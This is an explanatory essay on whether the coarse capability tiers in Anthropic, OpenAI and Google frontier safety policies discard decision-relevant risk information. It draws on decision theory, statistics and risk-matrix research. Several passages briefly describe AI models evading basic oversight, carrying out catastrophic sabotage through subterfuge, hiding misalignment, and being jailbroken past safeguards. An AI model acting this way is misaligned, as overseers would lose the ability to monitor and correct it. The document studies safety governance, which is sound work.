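# Do coarse capability tiers in frontier AI safety policies discard risk information that decisions need?

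## What are capability tiers, and what does each tier decide?

In a frontier safety policy, an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI and Google later published their own. The policies deal with a few extreme harms: biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control.

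All three companies sort models into a few capability tiers, separated by capability thresholds. A threshold is a described level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer uses evidence ranging from test scores to expert opinion to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI places a model below High, at High or at Critical. The tier determines which safeguards the company must have in place before it releases the model or, at Critical, while it is still building it. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters on its use, monitoring, and protection of its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run.

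Coarsening means replacing a fine-grained estimate with the broader category that contains it, and these developers do it deliberately. Following one case from start to finish helps show what information might be lost.

### From a threat to a safeguard

To set a threshold for biological weapons, analysts start with a threat scenario that describes who might do harm, by what route, and what stands in the way today. They then ask what a model would have to be able to do to remove that obstacle. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and define each threshold as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to take one of them. A threshold also needs a point of comparison. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a model's help to a would-be attacker only to the extent that it goes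 beyond what that person could have done with the tools of 2021.

OpenAI's biological evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea through acquiring materials to release. Testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that rarely refuses, at its highest settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

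Some of these tests are automated and run on every model the policy covers. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability. If the company wants more evidence, it orders a "deep dive", which can mean experts attacking the model, outside evaluators or wet lab studies. Google has "alert thresholds", meant to warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. An alert does not oblige Google to add safeguards. If staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may respond by moving the alert threshold.

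People decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads a report of the test results and weighs all the evidence it has, including how far it trusts the tests. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. Anthropic moved further from fixed scores in October 2024, when, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an argued case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

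Such a case is a rule-out judgment, a finding that the evidence is enough to say a model has not reached a threshold. When the case fails, the developer says it "cannot rule out" the threshold, which is weaker than saying the model has reached it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet legal requirements, explains that some tests can show that a model falls short of a threshold, but a strong result on them does not establish that the model has reached it. OpenAI adds that it has treated models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

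Staff choose safeguards based on the finding, test them, and judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For a model at one of its critical levels, Google also wants a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

### The levels

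The table gives the levels in Anthropic's version 3.4 (in force from 8 July 2026), OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025) and Google's version 3.1 (April 2026). OpenAI's levels may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. OpenAI was still using the levels in September 2026, when its *Safety overview* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for the safety documents the company wants before large training runs continue. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines.

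| Developer | Level | Ability described | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use them | Keep or improve the present "ASL-3" protections: filters, vetted access, jailbreak testing, security |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
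| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | An account of capabilities, propensities, monitoring and risk in its Risk Reports |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Can replace the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review |
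| OpenAI | Biological and chemical: High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | High-standard security; High-standard misuse safeguards before outside release |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical: Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole cycle with no human | No further development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
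| OpenAI | Cybersecurity: High | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations | As for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment in large internal deployments |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity: Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and runs novel attacks, with little human direction | The same halt |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement: High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | High-standard security |
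| OpenAI | AI self-improvement: Critical | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | The same halt |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear: Tracked | Helps actors of low to medium means enough for a material risk of significant harm | Proportionate safeguards; review of residual risk |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear: Critical | "Provides low to medium resourced actors uplift", with added expected harm at severe scale | Safeguards, safety case, Security Level 2+ |
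| Google | Cyber: Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Safeguards, safety case, Security Level 2+ |
| Google | Harmful manipulation: Critical (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Safeguards, safety case, Security Level 2+ |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness: Tracked | Knows its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out serious loss of human control | Periodic reviews of residual risk, including from internal use |
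| Google | AI research acceleration: Critical | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Safeguards, safety case, Security Level 3 |
| Google | AI research automation: Critical | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Safeguards, safety case, Security Level 4 |

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Google's security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND, where higher levels protect against more capable thieves.

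The three schemes are structured differently. OpenAI has two levels in each domain. It removed its former "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in running the policy. Google has a Tracked level below its Critical level for weapons and misalignment, but not for cyber or manipulation. Anthropic no longer uses a series of levels. It has four separate thresholds, each of which a model either has or has not reached, and it keeps its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only as names for safeguards already in place. Anthropic's entries in the last column cover only its own plans. The company also publishes a longer set of recommendations for the whole industry, but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

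A model's complete rating has only 27 possible values at OpenAI, which uses three domains with three tiers each, and only 16 at Anthropic, which uses four yes-or-no thresholds.

### Capability, compute, outcome and risk

Most entries in the table are capability thresholds. The same documents also set three other kinds of limit, which are easy to mix up.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation spent on training a model. A company knows this figure before it tests the model, but it is a weak measure of what the model can do. Lawmakers use compute thresholds to decide which models a rule covers. OpenAI notes that its legal document depends on such thresholds while the *Preparedness Framework* does not. Anthropic once used compute to help decide when to test. The October 2024 version of its policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute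 (computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training.

An outcome threshold describes an event or an amount of harm, and OpenAI has two. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a lower threshold, which includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The dollar thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Yet for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* match the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical tiers almost word for word. Because OpenAI uses nearly the same descriptions of capability with two very different definitions of harm, a reader cannot infer from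 a model's tier alone how much harm the company expects from it.

The thresholds for AI research also depend partly on outcomes. A model reaches Google's acceleration level only once its use has sped up AI progress, which developers have to observe in the world rather than test for beforehand. The second way to reach Anthropic's research threshold is similar, except that an expected doubling of the pace of progress counts as well as an observed one.

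A risk threshold states both a likelihood and a size of harm, such as at most one chance in a million per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Risk depends on capability, but also on the number of attackers, the strength of the safeguards and the number of people with access. The companies describe acceptable risk in words. OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google asks whether residual risk has come down to "an acceptable level". Some proposals would use numbers instead, but these are hard to estimate. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for several domains, though the tiers it publishes beside that statement describe abilities and contain no probabilities.

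### Where detail can drop out

Information about a model can lose detail at three points between the laboratory and the public.

Sorting test results into tiers discards information, and Anthropic's numerical threshold for automated research makes the loss easy to calculate. In the company's example, computation and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means squaring that, which gives the threshold of 81-fold growth. By the same arithmetic, progress at 1.1 times the old rate gives about 11-fold growth, and progress at 1.9 times gives about 65-fold. Both fall below the threshold on this criterion, although 65 is much closer to 81 than to 11. The number is not the whole test, since Anthropic also asks whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. But someone who learned only that a model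 was "below the threshold" could not tell whether the company's rate of progress had barely increased or nearly doubled.

Test scores can also rise sharply without a model reaching the next tier. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 scored 27% on these exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI still described High as a level that its coming models could reach.

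Tiers can discard uncertainty as well as scores. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and believed that the model met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A rule that treats "cannot rule out" as "crossed" assigns the same tier in both cases, so readers can distinguish these states of knowledge only from the accompanying explanation.

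Developers do make finer judgments than their tiers express. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the periodic documents in which the company argues for its estimate of the remaining risk from its models, grades the claims in its argument about misalignment. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, while one of the supporting arguments justifies only "somewhat unlikely". These are graded estimates in verbal form. A graded estimate is any judgment on a fine scale, such as a probability, a rate, or a range with its uncertainty.

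OpenAI's policy requires the same standard of safeguards for any two models at High for biology, even if one is just over the threshold and the other is far beyond it. Different levels can also lead to similar safeguards. Google recommends the same security level, 2+, at its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Anthropic responds to the threat of novel weapons with protections "at least as strong" as those it already has for known ones, applied to more kinds of use.

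Details that the tier leaves out can also affect the decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. When the Safety Advisory Group makes that decision, it has the full capability report, a report on how well the safeguards work, and an assessment of what other companies' models already make possible. Google lets its reviewers consider how widely it will deploy a model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones, so a small private release may need weaker safeguards than a public one at the same level. The policies leave reviewers a good deal of freedom in how much weight they give the original evidence.

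Companies have less of that freedom at some thresholds. OpenAI's rule at Critical is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must then get an outside review if it has cut important information from the public version of its Risk Report. The same label activates promises about delaying development, which depend on what competitors are doing. When a model is near one of these thresholds, a small difference in the evidence can greatly change what the company has to do.

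When a company publishes less than it knows, the capability tier may not be the cause. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, a lightly redacted version with all staff with regular clearance, and a further version with the public. It may cut material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or privacy, or keep dangerous details from spreading, and it commits to disclosing that it made each cut. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its evaluations in each domain and its reasons for releasing a model, but reserves the right to redact or summarize. Google says it will aim to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

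An outside review from November 2026 gives some idea of how much can depend on access to unpublished information. METR, which evaluates AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other unpublished company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could also redact non-public information from the review, though METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding relied heavily on the redacted material. GovAI welcomes Risk Reports as a gain in transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on companies reporting on themselves.

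Saying that tiers "discard" information is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that the information is deleted or that it isn't used in the decision. Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that reports how it did in testing, and these cards often contain detailed scores. OpenAI reports in its overview of Astra's safety that the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it refers readers to the full card for more. Anyone can look up such figures, but they may have had no influence on the tier or the safeguards, in which case the decision discarded them.

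The information lost when evidence is reduced to a tier matters only if it is decision-relevant, meaning that it would change which action is best for someone who has to act. A gap between two scores that call for identical safeguards does not qualify. Decision-makers also have different evidence. The Safety Advisory Group sees the underlying report, while a regulator or a business customer may have only the tier and whatever the company chose to publish with it. The question is whether a developer's use of tiers leaves facts unused that would have changed the best choice, which decision-makers this affects, and whether a graded estimate would have led them to use those facts.

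## When does sorting evidence into tiers cost a decision anything?

For a simple enough decision, the loss from sorting evidence into tiers can be calculated exactly. In such a decision, someone chooses among a few actions, knows the loss each would cause if the model were dangerous and if it were not, and has evidence that gives a probability of danger. A theorem from the early 1950s shows that the tier can never be more useful to this person than the probability estimate behind it. Whether it is less useful depends on where the tier boundaries lie and how much the person stands to lose.

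### Blackwell's theorem

Suppose two safety officers face the same decision about a model. One sees a graded estimate, such as a 40% chance that the model is dangerous, while her colleague sees only the tier that the estimate falls into. She can work out the tier from her estimate and do what he would have done, so on average she does at least as well. She does better if the estimate sometimes lets her choose a better action than he would.

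Blackwell (1951) turned this intuition into a general result in *Comparison of Experiments*. He called one source of evidence more informative than another if a statistician using it can match any expected losses achievable with the other, whatever actions are available. He proved that this holds whenever someone could produce the poorer evidence by scrambling the richer evidence. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states, such as "dangerous" and "not dangerous". Other mathematicians extended the converse to evidence with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

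Annie Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), give the modern form. There is an unknown state θ (here, whether the model is dangerous), a set of actions a, and a payoff u(a, θ) for each action in each state. A signal s is an observation whose probability depends on the state. Its value is the gain in expected payoff from seeing it before acting:

V(s) = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | s) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, θ))

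In the first term, the decision maker sees s, updates her beliefs and takes the best action, and we average over everything she might have seen. In the second, she acts on her prior beliefs alone. Another signal t is a "garbling" of s if someone could generate it from s without looking at the state again:

P(t | θ) = Σₛ γ(t | s) P(s | θ)

Here γ(t | s) is the chance of reporting t after seeing s. Sorting estimates into tiers is a simple garbling, because γ equals 1 for the tier that contains s and 0 for every other tier. By Blackwell's theorem, t is a garbling of s if and only if V(s) is at least as large as V(t) for every decision problem and every prior belief.

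Sorting evidence into tiers makes no difference to a particular decision if and only if, within each tier, a single action is best at every estimate that might occur there. To see why, plot each action's expected loss against the probability of danger, p. Each action gives a straight line, and someone who knows p can choose the action whose line is lowest at that point. These lowest points form a curve that can bend only downwards, so the average of its heights at two probabilities is never above its height at their average. If a tier contains two probabilities, the average of the heights is the expected loss for someone who knows which probability applies, and the height at the average is the expected loss for someone who knows only the tier. The two losses are equal when one action is best at both probabilities, because both points then lie on the same line.

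Evidence can therefore change someone's beliefs a good deal without improving her decision. An exercise in Liang's notes has two equally likely states and a test that is right 75% of the time. Suppose she runs the test a second time, independently. The two results agree five times in eight, and when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. When they disagree, they cancel out, and she has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Her overall success rate is still 75% (5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5). She would lose nothing by ignoring the second result in this decision, but she might lose a lot in one where the best choice at 90% confidence differs from the best choice at 75%.

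The theorem applies only to a single decision maker who updates her beliefs correctly and can read the evidence without effort or expense. It does not cover cases where a developer changes its behaviour because of what outsiders can see.

### A decision about safeguards

This example uses invented numbers to follow the loss through a whole decision. A developer has a model that is dangerous with probability p. A dangerous model released without safeguards will do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm from releasing the model that way is 100p. Standard safeguards have drawbacks equivalent to 5 units of harm and let through a fifth of the model's harm, for an expected total of 5 + 20p. Strict safeguards have drawbacks equivalent to 20 units and let through a fiftieth, for a total of 20 + 2p.

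Standard safeguards become the best choice when p rises above 0.0625, where 100p equals 5 + 20p. Strict ones do when p rises above 0.833, where 5 + 20p equals 20 + 2p. Suppose the developer's models come in four kinds, all equally likely.

| Probability of danger | No safeguards | Standard | Strict | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 20.04 | None |
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | Standard |
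| 0.40 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 20.8 | Standard |
| 0.90 | 90.0 | 23.0 | 21.8 | Strict |

A developer who knows each model's p loses 2, 7, 13 or 21.8, an average of 10.95. A developer who knows nothing about the individual model must use the average probability, 0.355. Standard safeguards are then the best choice, with an average loss of 12.10. Knowing p therefore reduces the average loss by 1.15. Under any system of tiers, a developer who responds sensibly to the tier loses at most 1.15 more on average than one who knows p.

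Suppose the developer sees only whether p is above or below 0.25. The average probability in the lower tier is 0.06, just under the cutoff for using safeguards, so the developer uses none on those models. In the upper tier the average is 0.65, and the developer uses standard safeguards. The cost is 12.00. The tiers preserve only 0.10 of the 1.15 that the estimate was worth, even though they separate the two safer kinds of model from the two more dangerous ones. The rest is lost through two mistakes. A model at 0.10 gets no safeguards and costs 10 instead of 7, and a model at 0.90 gets standard ones and costs 23 instead of 21.8.

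With three tiers split at 0.0625 and 0.833, the developer's loss is 10.95, the same as with full information. The middle tier still groups 0.10 with 0.40, a fourfold difference, but the developer doesn't need to tell them apart because standard safeguards are best in both cases.

The placement of tier boundaries matters more than the number of tiers. If the developer keeps two tiers but moves the boundary from 0.25 to 0.0625, the cost falls from 12.00 to 11.25. Three tiers split at 0.25 and 0.833 cost 11.70, which is more than two tiers split at 0.0625. Extra tiers help mainly when the designer does not know where the best action changes, because that point is likely to be closer to a boundary when tiers are narrow.

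OpenAI's decision to drop its "low" and "medium" levels fits this reasoning. If nothing the company did depended on the boundary between them, removing it did not harm the company's own decisions, though outsiders may have had a use for it. The developers' thresholds fit less well because they mostly describe abilities, whereas the cutoffs in the example also depend on what safeguards cost and how well they work. If the cost of standard safeguards fell from 5 to 2, the lower cutoff would drop from 0.0625 to 0.025, but a threshold that describes only abilities would not change.

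### Users with different stakes

Suppose a regulator assesses the same models and counts harm to people the developer would never have to compensate, so that an unprotected dangerous model does 400 units of harm. The safeguards cost the same as before and stop the same share of the harm, so the expected losses from the three options are 400p, 5 + 80p and 20 + 8p. The regulator's best choice changes when p is about 0.016 and again when it is about 0.21.

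The regulator's average loss is 17.50 with full information. It rises to 19.45, or 11% more, with the same three tiers that added nothing to the developer's loss. The increase comes from the middle tier, which merges models at 0.10 with models at 0.40. The regulator wants standard safeguards at 0.10 and strict ones at 0.40. Because it can't tell the two apart, its best option is to require strict safeguards for both, which raises its loss by 7.8 whenever the model is at 0.10.

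In that calculation, the regulator chooses its own response to each tier. But a frontier safety policy specifies the safeguards for each tier. If the regulator had to accept the safeguards that suit the developer, its average cost would rise to 21.30, 22% above the cost with full information.

| What the user sees | Developer's average cost | Regulator's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall average probability | 12.10 | 22.84 |
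| Two tiers, split at 0.25 | 12.00 | 17.50 |
| Three tiers, split at 0.0625 and 0.833 | 10.95 | 19.45 |
| The estimate itself | 10.95 | 17.50 |

The split at 0.25, which was almost useless to the developer, is perfect for the regulator. Which of the two systems is more informative therefore depends on who will use it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* illustrates this with an exercise in which two people with different payoffs prefer different signals. Blackwell's theorem ranks a signal above its own garblings, but it doesn't rank these two systems because neither is a garbling of the other.

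A designer who wants to serve both users without loss generally needs a boundary at every point where either user's decision changes, which means four boundaries and five tiers. A third user with different stakes could add two more boundaries, and with enough users the tiers become so narrow that the designer might as well publish the estimate.

Weather forecasters have long dealt with this problem. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay C for protection or risk losing L. If bad weather has probability p, going without protection costs pL on average, so the user should pay for protection when p exceeds C/L. Published estimates of C/L include 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for councils deciding whether to grit winter roads. A forecaster who announces only "rain" or "no rain" in effect chooses one cutoff for everybody. In Richardson's example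 of rain forecasts five days ahead, a yes/no forecast gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. If forecasters publish the probability, users can apply their own cutoffs.

### Combining estimates and following a trend

Tiers lose more information when an analyst has to multiply them. Suppose that an attacker must get through five stages to make a weapon, and that an analyst rates the chance of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones, as "medium", meaning between 0.2 and 0.6. Each rating spans a factor of three, but the chance of getting through all five stages could be anywhere from 0.00032 to 0.078, a factor of 243. If that were the probability of danger in the developer's problem, the developer should use standard safeguards at the top of the range and none at the bottom.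 An analyst with a graded estimate for each stage could multiply the estimates and carry their uncertainty through to the result.

People sometimes number the tiers and multiply the numbers, which can rank hazards in the wrong order because the numbers show only the order of the tiers, not the size of the gaps between them. For example, suppose likelihood and severity are each scored from 1 to 5, and each step represents a tenfold increase. A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, while a hazard with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6, even though its expected harm is ten times smaller.

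Tiers also make trends hard to follow. Imagine two developers whose newest models both stand at 0.70. One company's last three models stood at 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70, and the other's at 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70. The three tiers that suited the developer in the earlier example would put all six models in the middle tier. If strict safeguards take a year to build, the first company should begin now, because another step of the same size would put its next model at 0.95, well past the cutoff. The second company can probably wait. The same safeguards are best for both companies today, so tiers that lose nothing for today's decision can still lose a lot for decisions about preparation. Google's alert thresholds partly address this, but one extra boundary gives little information about how fast a developer's numbers are rising.

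### Splitting a scale in two

Statisticians have measured how coarsening affects evidence, separately from its effect on decisions. Psychologists and doctors often take a graded measurement, such as a symptom score or a patient's age, and divide people into "high" and "low". *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) shows that if two normally distributed variables have correlation r, splitting one of them at its median reduces the correlation to about 0.80r.

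The factor of 0.798 is the correlation between a normally distributed variable and a label that records only which half of the distribution a case falls in. It equals the variable's average distance from its mean, which is √(2/π) standard deviations. The label is related to the outcome only through the original variable, so if the variable's correlation with the outcome is r, the label's is 0.798r. The share of the outcome's variation that a measurement explains is the square of its correlation with the outcome, so the label explains 64% as much as the original variable.

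With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 cases, a researcher who keeps the full scale has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. After a median split the chance falls to 57%, the same as if the researcher had kept the full scale but discarded 30 of the 80 cases. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, likewise describe a median split as equivalent to losing a third of the data, and report a greater loss when the measurement follows a lopsided exponential distribution.

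A cut away from the middle of the scale loses more information. Cohen calculated that a split one standard deviation from the mean keeps 44% of the explained variation, and a split at one and a half standard deviations keeps 27%. Capability thresholds are meant to pick out unusual models, so they are likely to sit towards one end of the scale. However, these percentages measure how well the label tracks the outcome over the entire range, not how much worse a decision becomes. In the safeguard example, three tiers made the estimate much less precise without making the developer's decision any worse.

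Cohen also noted that if the outcome jumps at some point on the scale, dividing the scale there can even raise the correlation. He considered such cases uncommon in the behavioural sciences and thought that researchers could handle them better by fitting a curve to the full data. They may be less rare in AI safety. Perhaps a model that can do four-fifths of an attack is no use to a novice, while a model that can do all of it is very dangerous. A threshold at the complete attack would then capture most of what matters about the model. But analysts need the full data to find out whether risk jumps or rises gradually, and they lose that data if they keep only the tiers. As Royston and colleagues point out, splitting data into two groups makes it impossible to see any curve in the relationship.

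Their paper also calls two classes "necessary and sensible" in the clinic, where a doctor has to treat a patient or not, but objects to the same split in research, where nobody has to act yet. This suggests that AI developers could sensibly keep the estimate graded while they compare models, combine evidence and look for trends, and sort it into tiers only when someone has to choose a safeguard.

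Royston and colleagues also warn against searching for the best cutoff in the same data used to test it. A researcher who tries many cutoffs and keeps the one with the most impressive result has a 25 to 50% chance of a false positive, instead of the nominal 5%. Results are also hard to compare when each team picks its own cutoff. An earlier review of breast cancer studies had found 19 different cutoffs for a single measure of tumour growth.

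### When tiers put risks in the wrong order

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An analyst places each hazard in a cell, and the cell gives the hazard's priority, often as a colour. Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these rankings often do not reflect an underlying numerical ranking. People widely believe that they do, according to *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late.

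Coarsening can give unequal risks the same rating. Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. More surprisingly, he found that a matrix can give the smaller risk the higher rating, because the analyst coarsens likelihood and severity separately before combining them.

Suppose a risk matrix has two rows and two columns. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with a boundary at 0.5, and the risk is their product. Hazards that are low on both scales are rated "low", and hazards that are high on just one are rated "medium". A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, with a risk of 0.14, while a hazard with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65 is rated medium, with a risk of only 0.065. Among all hazards whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, every one rated medium has a smaller risk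 than every one rated low, so setting priorities among them at random would work better than using the matrix. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in this situation, where the more severe hazards tend to be the less likely ones.

Sorting a single estimate into tiers cannot cause such a reversal, because a higher tier then always means a higher estimate. The reversal is also consistent with Blackwell's theorem, because the harm comes from taking the labels at face value. A rational reader who knew that likelihood and severity added up to 0.75 would learn to treat "medium" as the safer label.

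The capability tiers of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sort models mostly by ability, so within a domain they should order models correctly by capability, but not necessarily by risk, which also depends on access and safeguards. A model just above a threshold may be less dangerous than one just below it if only a few vetted laboratories can use the first and anybody can download the second. Developers can allow for this when they judge residual risk, but a reader who sees only the tier cannot.

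Cox also showed that the categories are not a sound basis for dividing a budget among countermeasures, and that users may give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to interpret the categories themselves. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) extends the list to 24 problems, including neglect of uncertainty, and recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods, which are usable only if someone can produce the quantities.

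### Noisy estimates and fallible readers

Defenders of tiers can fairly reply that no real decision maker meets Blackwell's assumptions. Real estimates are rough and sometimes biased, and the people who read them make mistakes. They may take a number such as 0.37 to be more precise than the tests can support, and a good tier might prevent that error.

Noise in the tests does not by itself justify tiers. Blackwell's theorem already allows for noisy evidence, since a rational reader gives a poor test little weight. Splitting a noisy measurement into groups adds further error. Royston and colleagues reject the argument that an imprecise measurement becomes more reliable when split into two groups, because the split weakens its correlation with the true values. However, tiers discard less useful information when the tests are noisy. If the tests could not distinguish a model at 0.10 from one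 at 0.40, the best estimate for either would be 0.25, and the regulator would lose nothing by putting both in the same tier.

There are exceptions for particular statistical methods. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examines a scale that psychiatrists use to rate how well patients respond to lithium. In simulated data where one end of the scale was more reliable than the other, a split near the tail gave a better chance of detecting a relationship than a standard correlation on the full scale, because the correlation treats all scores as equally reliable. An analyst who knew which end was noisy could give those scores less weight and do at least as well without the split. Still, the result shows a real risk in feeding raw capability scores into a formula.

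Bias is a different problem, and tiers do not correct it. If a developer's staff estimate 0.05 when the true probability is 0.10, they will place the model in the lowest of the three tiers and leave it without safeguards. When estimates are biased in a consistent direction, Richardson recommends relabelling each one with how often the event has actually occurred after forecasters gave that estimate. That works for rain, because forecasters can check their estimates every day, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. The lack of a record also makes it hard to check whether a tier boundary is in the right place.

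The best argument for tiers is that people can misuse exact estimates. Suppose that an official treats any probability below 0.15 as zero. Given the exact estimates in the developer's problem, the official leaves models at 0.10 unprotected, and the average loss is 11.70. If the official is told only the tier, with boundaries at 0.0625 and 0.833 and safeguards attached, the average loss falls to 10.95, so less information leads to a better decision. Mark Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows how general the problem is. Among rules that systematically distort beliefs, counting Bayes' law as the case with no distortion, only Bayes' law guarantees that more information never hurts in any decision and strictly helps in some.

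In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or reject real loan applications in simplified form, and paid them for each correct decision. Some got no help, some saw an AI system's risk score as a probability, and some were told only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%. Participants given the 50% cutoff were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full probability, which closed 40% of the gap between the accuracy of those who saw the probability and the accuracy possible with ideal use of the information. They were also about 7% faster.

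Coarse tiers can improve decisions because people who misjudge a score go wrong mainly over a certain range. If the designer merges that range with neighbouring values where readers would have chosen correctly, they choose correctly across the whole merged range. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that full disclosure is best when readers update correctly. They also prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if a reader updates incorrectly, a designer who knows what the reader already believes can always divide the scores into two tiers that work better than the full score.

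This improvement may not carry over to frontier AI. It came from a cutoff at 50%, the point where someone relying on the score alone should switch from rejecting to approving, given equal rewards for both kinds of correct decision. That cutoff did better than the full score and better than cutoffs at 30% and 70%. The cutoff also matters in the safeguard example, where two tiers split at 0.25 would give the official who ignores small probabilities a loss of 12.00, more than with the exact numbers. The loan specialists also had no useful knowledge beyond the score, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a full report and expert opinion to weigh. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that a concurrent study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which online participants checked facts, found no benefit from coarsening.

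Al-Najjar and Pai (2014) offer another defence, based on how people choose decision rules. In their model, people with little data choose coarse rules because a rule that responds to every small difference will fit chance patterns in the data. They choose coarser rules when they have less data, and may also do so when the stakes rise. AI developers have tested few models near any threshold and have seen few catastrophes, so they could hardly learn separate best responses to probabilities of 0.31 and 0.34. It is therefore reasonable for them to have only a handful of safeguard packages.

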